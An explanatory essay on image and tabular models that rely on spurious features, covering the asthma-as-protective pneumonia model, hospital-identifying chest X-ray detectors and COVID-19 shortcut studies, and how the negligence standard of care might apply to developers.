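# The standard of care when deployed AI relies on causally illegitimate features

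## Illegitimate features and the law of negligence: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from past examples to predict an outcome, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether an applicant will repay a loan. The developer supplies inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match most of them. The model can come to rely on any feature of the inputs that improves the match, whether or not it has anything to do with the outcome. A pneumonia model can therefore score well by relying on the metal marker that one hospital's technicians place beside the patient, and then fail at a hospital that places its markers differently. If a patient is harmed as a result, a court may have to decide whether the developer took enough care. In the United States and England, that question falls mainly under the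 law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

A causally illegitimate feature is an input, or a pattern in the inputs, that predicts the outcome in the data but has no link to it that would be a proper ground for the decision under domain causal knowledge. Domain causal knowledge is what practitioners and scientists in a field understand about which factors produce an outcome. Whether a feature is a proper ground depends on the task as well as on the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, illustrates this with photographs of birds. Waterbirds appear mostly against water, so a model can sort waterbirds from landbirds by the background. The background is irrelevant to recognising the bird, so its correlation with the answer is spurious, however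 strong. It would become the relevant feature if the task were to sort the birds by habitat, and the plumage would then be spurious.

Models commonly rely on illegitimate features. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the features that models have relied on, often with high accuracy on average but poor accuracy for particular groups of people.

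### Four kinds of illegitimate feature

A causal graph helps to tell the cases apart. It has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. To find the direction of an arrow, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had altered the image beforehand. Altering the image could not change a laboratory's finding on a skin biopsy, so the arrow runs from the disease to the image. It could change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour by eye, so in that case the arrow runs from the image to the label.

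Recording artefacts come from how someone made or collected the data. In the graph for the hospital's marker, one arrow runs from the hospital to the marker, and another runs from the hospital, through the kind of patient it admits, to the disease. No arrow joins the marker and the disease. The hospital is a confounder, a third factor that makes the two correlate by influencing both. An artefact can also arise without a confounder, for instance when a developer takes images of ill people from one archive and images of healthy people from another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) draws this selection bias as an arrow from the outcome and an arrow from the feature, both pointing to "selected for the dataset". The outcome and the feature are then correlated among the selected cases, even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

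When a feature is a trace of treatment or of a staff decision, the arrows run from the disease to a doctor's suspicion, then to something the doctor does, and then to the image or the record. Suppose a dermatologist who suspects melanoma draws an ink ring around the mole before photographing it. The ring predicts melanoma, perhaps rather well, but a model that relies on it only repeats the dermatologist's opinion, and the ring will be missing when patients photograph their own moles at home. Treatment also has its own arrow to the outcome. If a hospital gives its most endangered patients the most intensive care, and the care works, the records will show these patients doing well, and a model can then treat a sign of danger as reassuring.

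A wrong target is a fault in the answers that the developer supplies for training. They record a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the developer wants to predict. In the graph, one arrow runs to the proxy from the thing of interest and another from somewhere else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hiring tool that Amazon trained on earlier human decisions. An applicant's ability presumably influenced those decisions, but so did gender, and the tool came to favour men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The feature accurately predicted past hiring decisions, but those decisions were the wrong target. Medical images have a milder version of the problem. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on radiologists' outlines learns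 to reproduce their way of drawing, which may differ from the true anatomy.

Experts disagree about the causal role of other traits, such as race or sex. One draws a causal graph with an arrow from the trait through biology to a disease, another draws the arrow through income, housing and access to care, and a third thinks the trait mostly influences how doctors test for and record the disease. Data on the trait and the outcome alone fit all three graphs. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) gives a less charged example from hiring, a hypothetical model that favours degrees from prestigious universities because many successful employees hold one. A causal analysis might show that success depends on skills rather than prestige, in which case the model is turning away skilled people who studied elsewhere.

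### When a non-causal feature is a fair one

The simpler rule of forbidding every feature that does not cause the outcome would fail in medicine, because diagnosis mostly means inferring a cause from its effects. For example, pneumonia produces the shadow on the X-ray. Moraffah and colleagues therefore count as causal features an outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Statisticians call this set the outcome's Markov blanket. Once a model has all of these features, no other variable improves the prediction.

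The Markov blanket is not a test of legitimacy either. A dermatologist might draw a ring around a mole because she felt something the camera missed. The ring is then an effect of the disease and carries information found nowhere else in the data. A purely statistical selection would therefore keep it, even though it is useless as a basis for a diagnosis that is supposed to help the dermatologist.

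A feature can also be useful with no causal path to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* sets out the standard example, the barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings the storm, so a sailor acts sensibly by shortening sail when the mercury drops, even though the drop does not cause the storm. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give a second case, in which the brightness of the night sky predicts the range of the tide because the phase of the moon drives both. These predictions hold as long as nothing disturbs the link. If someone carries a barometer up a mountain, the mercury falls even in fine weather, as anyone who knows why barometers work would expect.

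Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, takes a stricter view and supports it with a theorem. Under the theorem, a predictor that uses spurious features must do badly in at least one environment, whereas a predictor that uses only causal features does as well as possible in all of them. This result depends heavily on how the proof classifies features. It counts a feature as spurious if its relation to the outcome changes in some environment, and as causal if that relation never changes. By that standard, a barometer used only at sea level would count as causal, even though its reading does not cause the weather. The theorem gives good reason to distrust unstable links, but it does not help a developer identify them. That requires knowing how the feature and the outcome come to be connected.

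Machine-learning researchers rarely use causal definitions to decide whether a feature is illegitimate. Bell and Wang examined 65 papers in the first round of their study and found very few that did. Instead they found four grounds on which researchers call a correlation bad: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, no human would use it, or it does harm. A correlation can meet one of these grounds without meeting the others. For example, a model might discover a true sign of disease that no radiologist has ever used. Domain knowledge can be incomplete, so a feature that it cannot yet explain calls for investigation into how the feature arises before anyone declares it illegitimate. Reliance on context is not always harmful either. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for image classifiers, concedes that people use context all the time, and it treats a feature as harmful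 only when the feature is enough to trigger a prediction with the object itself missing from the picture.

### Why the usual test misses the problem

Developers commonly split their data at random into one part for training and another for testing. The two parts then share the same patterns, including accidental ones. Geirhos and colleagues call the result shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that gives right answers on the training and test data but fails when conditions change.

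In a simple demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. To distinguish these rules from the intended one, a test must use pictures that differ systematically from the training set. Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because very large datasets contain shortcuts too.

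An example with two hospitals shows how large the error can be. Suppose hospitals A and B each image 1,000 patients, and 90% of the patients at A are ill but only 10% of those at B. Only A's images carry a tag. A rule that labels patients ill if their image has the tag and healthy if it doesn't is right about 900 patients at each hospital, or 90% overall, without using any of the pixels that show the lungs. If A then opens a screening clinic and the share of its patients who are ill falls to 10%, the rule will still label all 1,000 of A's patients ill, but it will be right about only 100 of them.

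By comparison, a model that bases its predictions on the lungs might correctly classify 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones. Its accuracy would then be 85% whatever share of patients were ill.

| Where and when | Accuracy of the tag rule | Accuracy of the lung model |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals, original data | 90% | 85% |
| Hospital A after the change | 10% | 85% |
| Both hospitals after the change | 50% | 85% |

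A developer who chose between the two rules on the original data would have picked the tag rule. Separate figures for each hospital would have revealed the flaw immediately, because the rule clears every patient at B, including the 100 who are ill. A test at a third hospital might have missed it. If that hospital uses no tag and 5% of its patients are ill, the rule labels everyone healthy and is 95% accurate without finding a single case. The value of external validation (testing a model on data from places or periods not used to build it) therefore depends on the choice of places and measures.

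The flaw can be stated exactly in terms of causal inference. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Fokoué distinguishes between what one may conclude from seeing a value and what would happen if one set it. In the original data, the probability of disease given the tag, P(ill | tag), is 0.9. If a technician added the tag to images picked at random from all 2,000, the probability of disease among the tagged images, P(ill | do(tag)), would be 0.5, the same as among the rest. A paired-input test applies this idea to the model. The tester runs the model on two inputs that differ in only one feature and compares the outputs. If adding the tag to an image from B changes the output from "healthy" to "ill", the model relies on the tag.

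### Negligence, custom and strict liability

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the injured person can sue. Negligence is the most general of the torts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out four elements that a claimant must ordinarily prove:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care;
- breach: the defendant fell short of it;
- causation: the breach caused the injury;
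- harm: the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection between them was direct enough, which normally means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated an injury of this sort. Courts compensate bodily injury and property damage more readily than purely financial loss, so a patient whose pneumonia was missed is in a better position than an applicant who was refused a job or a loan.

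English law has much the same elements. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement on unintended harm. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. Where no contract governs, it expects negligence to apply and sees no conceptual obstacle to applying it, though the outcome will depend heavily on the facts.

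Breach is the element that matters most for illegitimate features. The standard of care is the level of care that the law requires of a person in a given position, and for most people it is reasonable care under all the circumstances. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, names three primary factors, which H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open casebook, reproduces: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. The Hand formula, which takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand, puts these factors into an inequality. A precaution is due when

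B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Strictly speaking, the right-hand side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. A check that cannot find the fault is not worth much, however grave the fault. All three quantities are also those that a careful person could have estimated beforehand, since hindsight makes most accidents look probable.

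Reasonable care differs from custom, which is what others in the same trade or profession usually do. In an ordinary negligence claim, custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not decide the case, because a whole trade may be careless. Doctors are the main exception. The Congressional Research Service explains that they generally owe their patients the care that prevails in the medical community, so professional practice largely sets the standard. If hardly any AI developers check which features their models rely on, those who don't would meet a standard based on custom but might all fall short of reasonable care. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) reports an earlier suggestion by the legal writer Gerstner that makers of expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, should meet the standard of an expert or at least of a professional.

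Under strict products liability in American law, a commercial seller must pay for an injury caused by a defective product, even without proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the product was defective at the time of sale. What the developer examined before release would then matter much less, and the main question would be whether reliance on a hospital's tag is a defect. How far strict liability extends to software is unsettled. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that currently clearly applies to AI developers. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that is to derive its principles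 from existing tort doctrine.

### Why, or only how well?

Does reasonable care include checking why a model makes its predictions, or only how accurate they are? Every measurement of accuracy, including external validation, shows only how well the model predicts. Checking why means identifying the features the model relies on and comparing them with what is known about causes in that domain.

There is a respectable case for basing the standard of care on accuracy alone. An answer injures a patient only if it is wrong, whatever the reason behind it. The tools for detecting illegitimate features are also weak. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but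 often fail on data unlike the training data. A legal duty to look for such features may also backfire. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers of the most capable models from investigating and disclosing risks, since whatever they find may become evidence against them.

However, accuracy measured before release describes past data, and accuracy after release is often hard to measure. Castro and colleagues point out that the images a model receives in the clinic do not come with confirmed diagnoses, so its performance there is difficult or even impossible to assess. A wrong target is a worse problem, because the test answers contain the same error as the training answers. The model will keep passing tests at every hospital or firm that records the same proxy, and only someone who compares the target with the model's purpose can notice the error. In such cases,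 the dispute about breach is about whether a doctor, recruiter or lender who reviewed the inputs and the target before release would have foreseen the problem.

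## A pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by predicting which patients could safely recover at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan et al., 1995) explains that a doctor unsure about sending a patient home would consult a model, ideally one simple enough to work through on paper. The researchers trained and tested several kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. Clinicians chose 46 findings as inputs, including age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

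One method produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that it learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana had worked on the original project, but the paper gives no figures for these admissions, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes the explanation only as something researchers suspect. The inputs covered the patients' condition but not their treatment, so the models could not be used to confirm the explanation and could not adjust for the effect of intensive care.

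### Why a true pattern was dangerous

The rule correctly described what happened to asthmatic patients under the care they received. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care. The records gave P(death | asthma), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). As an invented example, suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records puts their risk at 5%, well below the average of 11%. If doctors then send 1,000 of them home, 200 die instead of 50.

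Ordinary testing could not have revealed this. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die, and one of Ambrosino and colleagues' rule sets met that target. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. But all of them had been in hospital, so the test didn't show how many would have died at home. The rules would also have passed external validation at any hospital that sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care.

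The researchers knew that their data had this gap. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) states their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Sending patients home at random to test this would have been unethical, so they suggested a later trial in which only some doctors would have the model's advice. Asthma is a counterexample to the assumption, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have recognised that.

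Asthma, unlike a hospital's tag on an X-ray, is something a doctor ought to consider, but the model scored it as lowering risk when it raises risk. A reviewer who saw only the list of inputs would have approved asthma as an input, as the project's own clinicians did. To find the error, the reviewer had to see how asthma changed the model's risk score.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could read. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but it worried that a network might contain similar faults that nobody knew about, such as a low risk score for pregnant women if they, too, had received unusually intensive treatment. It therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that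 gives each feature a single weight. The logistic regression also gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk, but the team could change that weight.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. A model of this kind gives each feature a score and adds the scores up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

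Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that scores every value of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ scores each combination of values of two features. The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

A doctor can read the age curve like any other graph, with age along the bottom and risk up the side. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7, and a negative score lowers them. *GAM Changer* (2021), which introduced software for editing such models, gives the asthma score as −0.2. That would reduce a predicted risk of 10% to about 8.3%. The pairwise terms appear as coloured maps, one of which shows that among patients with cancer the youngest have the highest risk. These graphs are the model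 itself rather than an approximation of it, so changing a curve changes the predictions in a known way.

The readable model was also the most accurate in the comparison at predicting death from pneumonia. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it was almost as accurate as the best model. The table gives each model's AUC on the two tasks, with pneumonia first. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

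| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences on pneumonia are small, and the comparison leaves out the neural network. Caruana and colleagues put its earlier lead over logistic regression on these records at about 0.02, which would place it roughly level with the additive model.

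The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more intensive care. The original project's researchers had missed both patterns, even though they had readable models. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no recorded values in that range because the database stored both normal and missing rates as zero. Risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. Curves like these rarely show why something is odd, but the first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the fall probably came from having very few patients that old.

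### What the check required

Wang and colleagues later edited the same pneumonia model on a video call, where a machine-learning researcher made each change after discussing it with a physician and two other researchers. They smoothed the rise in risk between ages 81 and 87 and removed the fall after 100, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. They also set the asthma score to zero. The software logs every edit, lets the editor note the reason and requires a final confirmation before saving.

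Such a session takes little effort relative to the harm it might prevent, at least for a model with 56 terms. The hospital readmission model had 4,456, far too many to examine one by one, and Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting terms by importance. Reviewers could then miss a dangerous term that affects few patients. Clinicians may also be reluctant to do this work during treatment. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians who looked at explanations of individual heart-attack predictions said the explanations would take significant time to interpret. They were more interested in overall performance and regulatory approval. This favours one careful review before release over leaving every doctor to check every prediction.

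Someone must also have the authority to change the model. A hospital that buys a model may employ the right clinician but have no access to the curves, in which case only the developer can make the correction. But when Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the software, one worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted, and another preferred retraining to editing by hand. The right edit also depends on which error is worse. The physician on the team accepted more false alarms in a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the researchers would accept fewer in a model for prostate-cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

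### What deleting a term leaves behind

Caruana and colleagues centre each curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. Removing the asthma curve does not remove everything the model has learned about asthmatic patients, because other features carry some of the same information. These include wheezing and the number of diseases a patient has, since Cooper and colleagues' 1997 study lists asthma among the ten conditions in that count. If training assigned part of the benefit of intensive care to these features, that part remains when an editor sets the asthma curve to zero.

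Deleting the asthma column and retraining can make matters worse, because the remaining features take over its work. In a simple linear model with two features, asthma and wheezing, the new score for wheezing is

new wheezing score = old wheezing score + (asthma score × d),

where d is the difference between the share of wheezing patients who have asthma and the share of other patients who do. Suppose the scores are +0.1 for wheezing and −0.2 for asthma, and 60% of wheezing patients have asthma but only 10% of the others. Then d is 0.5 and the new wheezing score is zero. The model now understates the danger for wheezing patients who have never had asthma. The sum is only approximate for the pneumonia model, but Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the other curves. They do not measure how much of the asthma effect would survive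 a deletion. Training methods that penalise reliance on a named feature have to deal with the same overlap.

A score of zero for asthma is safer but still wrong, because it gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and Caruana and colleagues state that their risk without hospital care is much higher than average. The true figure cannot be learned from the hospital records, so a doctor would have to estimate it or find it in other data. Wang and colleagues therefore call their edit conservative and say that further experiments are needed.

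### Should medicine demand this understanding?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that interpretability should not be a general requirement for medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Confidence in a theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If medical theory is so unreliable, London argues, then choosing a less accurate model because its workings look sensible will lead to avoidable deaths. He thinks models should instead be tested carefully on the exact task they will perform.

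London also discusses the asthma case and denies that the model was biased, since it correctly predicted who would die under standard care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Nearly every patient's outcome reflects treatment, so correcting the asthma score alone would not make the model suitable for deciding admissions. London would limit each model to uses it had passed tests for, including trials comparing it with current practice.

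This is a good diagnosis, but it does not remove the need for causal knowledge. Someone had to realise that predicting deaths in hospital and choosing whom to admit were different tasks, and the asthma rule made the difference visible before any patient was at risk. A trial might have exposed the fault later, after harming asthmatic patients in it, or might have missed it if the model did well on average and few of the patients had asthma. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker than it looks, because doctors had given people aspirin and seen what happened, whereas nobody had sent these asthmatic patients home.

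Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the idea that doctors must usually choose between accuracy and understanding. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are well organised and the features are meaningful, and that a readable model helps its developers find errors in the data. Separate explanations of an unreadable model are a poor substitute, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would require developers to report how well readable methods do on the same task.

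The pneumonia project supports Rudin on accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models on a second group of patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863 and the readable rules reached 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression reached only 0.774, but it had scored 0.829 with half the training data, so its poor final result may reflect how the team built that model more than the limits of simple models in general.

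Readability was not enough, however. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma was protective, and any of them could have satisfied Rudin's rule with that error uncorrected. The error was caught because a person read the model and knew enough medicine to object. A standard of care that required a readable model but no review could leave such an error in place.

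Recent work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) agrees with Rudin, though it concedes that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) adds that even good, stable explanations of an unreadable model may be of little clinical use. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) addresses the cause of the asthma problem more directly, with a method for showing which patient characteristics confound the link between treatment and outcome. The method works only on measured characteristics and needs patients who received different treatments. The original database included only hospital patients, so it could not have shown what happens to asthmatic patients at home.

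*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. The pneumonia model was meant to advise a doctor, who might well overrule a low risk score for a patient with asthma. But the doctor would be less likely to question a low score based on a history of chest pain.

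## Chest X-ray models that read the hospital instead of the lungs

The Pittsburgh pneumonia model had named inputs that a doctor could review one by one, but the inputs to an X-ray model are unnamed pixels. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, contains about 50,000 numbers, and training can combine them into a feature that nobody has named, such as the make of the scanner. Finding out what such a model relies on therefore requires experiments.

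### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays still worked at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. As far as they knew, nobody had checked this before. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained copies of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives the AUC of each version on images outside its training data.

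| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients but only 0.815 in Indiana. Even without the Indiana data, there was a sign that it was relying on the hospital. On each hospital's own patients, it did about as well as the version trained on that hospital alone. It gained only on the pooled test, which also compares ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. Knowing the hospital helps greatly with those comparisons, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did.

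After outside reviewers had commented on their analysis, the researchers measured this advantage by ranking images by the hospital's pneumonia rate and nothing else. For a rule that gives only two scores,

AUC = ½ (1 + s − h),

where s is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and h is the share of the other images that do. In the full dataset s is 0.915 and h is 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. On the test images the rule scored 0.861 without using a single pixel.

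A network can rely on the hospital only if it can recognise it from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heat maps showed that it relied strongly on the technicians' metal left-right markers. Covering the markers would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and file compression may all leave traces that identify the hospital.

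A model for use at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network sorted 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

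A pneumonia detector may be able to recognise the hospital without relying on it. Zech and colleagues tested for this reliance by assembling groups of 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the detector scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the score at the original two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The effect was similar when nearly all the cases came from NIH (0.849 and 0.683). Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise at Mount Sinai and NIH is large and has no other obvious cause.

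The pooled version scored highest of the three in Indiana, so the study does not show that developers should avoid pooling data. The danger is that a hospital would expect a score of 0.931 and get 0.815. Mount Sinai's labelling software also caused part of the difference in pneumonia rates, because it counted an image as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

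### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated what such detectors had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had released instructions instead of finished models, so DeGrave's team built a representative detector and hundreds of variants.

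They built their first dataset in the usual way, taking positives from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120 images. For the second dataset, they looked for more similar sources and used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one with 1,596 positive images and the other with 96,270 negative images. The same research team had published both, but the collections covered different periods and the positives came from more hospitals.

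Detectors trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The researchers measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, so this presumably means that the detectors lost half of their margin above 0.5, for example by falling from 0.98 to 0.74. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer misleading patterns, but detectors trained on it also did well on new images from the same dataset and poorly on the other.

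The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They ran this check because images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of the disease than images of people who merely tested positive, which might have explained the drop. The drop also remained when they used simpler networks.

To find out what the detectors relied on, the team first used explanation maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The team then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

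Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by nearly 280 for the positive one. The shoulders tended to be higher in the frame in positive images, and moving them to the top corners of a negative image multiplied its odds by about 700. For each edit, the researchers also made 1,000 random changes of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. These results come from individual images, so they show that the detectors relied on these features, but not how much the features contributed to average accuracy. The researchers' estimate that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease is less certain.

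Other work found the same weakness. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published detectors whose AUC was above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset. Their performance dropped steeply on other images, and they could not distinguish between the kinds of patient a clinic would see when tested on data from a hospital. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a 2021 review, concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it identified was of potential clinical use.

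Better data seem to have helped. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one specific difference between positive and negative images. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The detector in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets. That is lower than 0.93, but a hospital could have relied on the figure more safely. The hospital would also have learned that the detector, at its fixed threshold, found only about half of the patients with COVID-19.

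### Chest drains, skin markings and MedCLIP

Traces of treatment can mislead a model at any hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. Zech and colleagues warned that a model relying on drains could miss the collapse in an emergency patient who had not yet received a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later measured the effect on NIH images, where a network had an AUC of 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for patients without. The second figure matters more because those patients still need a diagnosis. Dermatology has a similar problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists surgical skin markings among the features that diagnostic models have exploited, so the dermatologist's ink ring is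 not just hypothetical.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for signs that MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, relied on drains. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 probes at successive depths. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. For pneumothorax on NIH images, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. The final probe's probabilities were overconfident, and confidence in the positive cases rose sharply across the probes in the later layers. Earlier experiments had found such late rises when a network relied on an artificial mark in one part of the image, so the researchers took these results as signs of reliance on drains.

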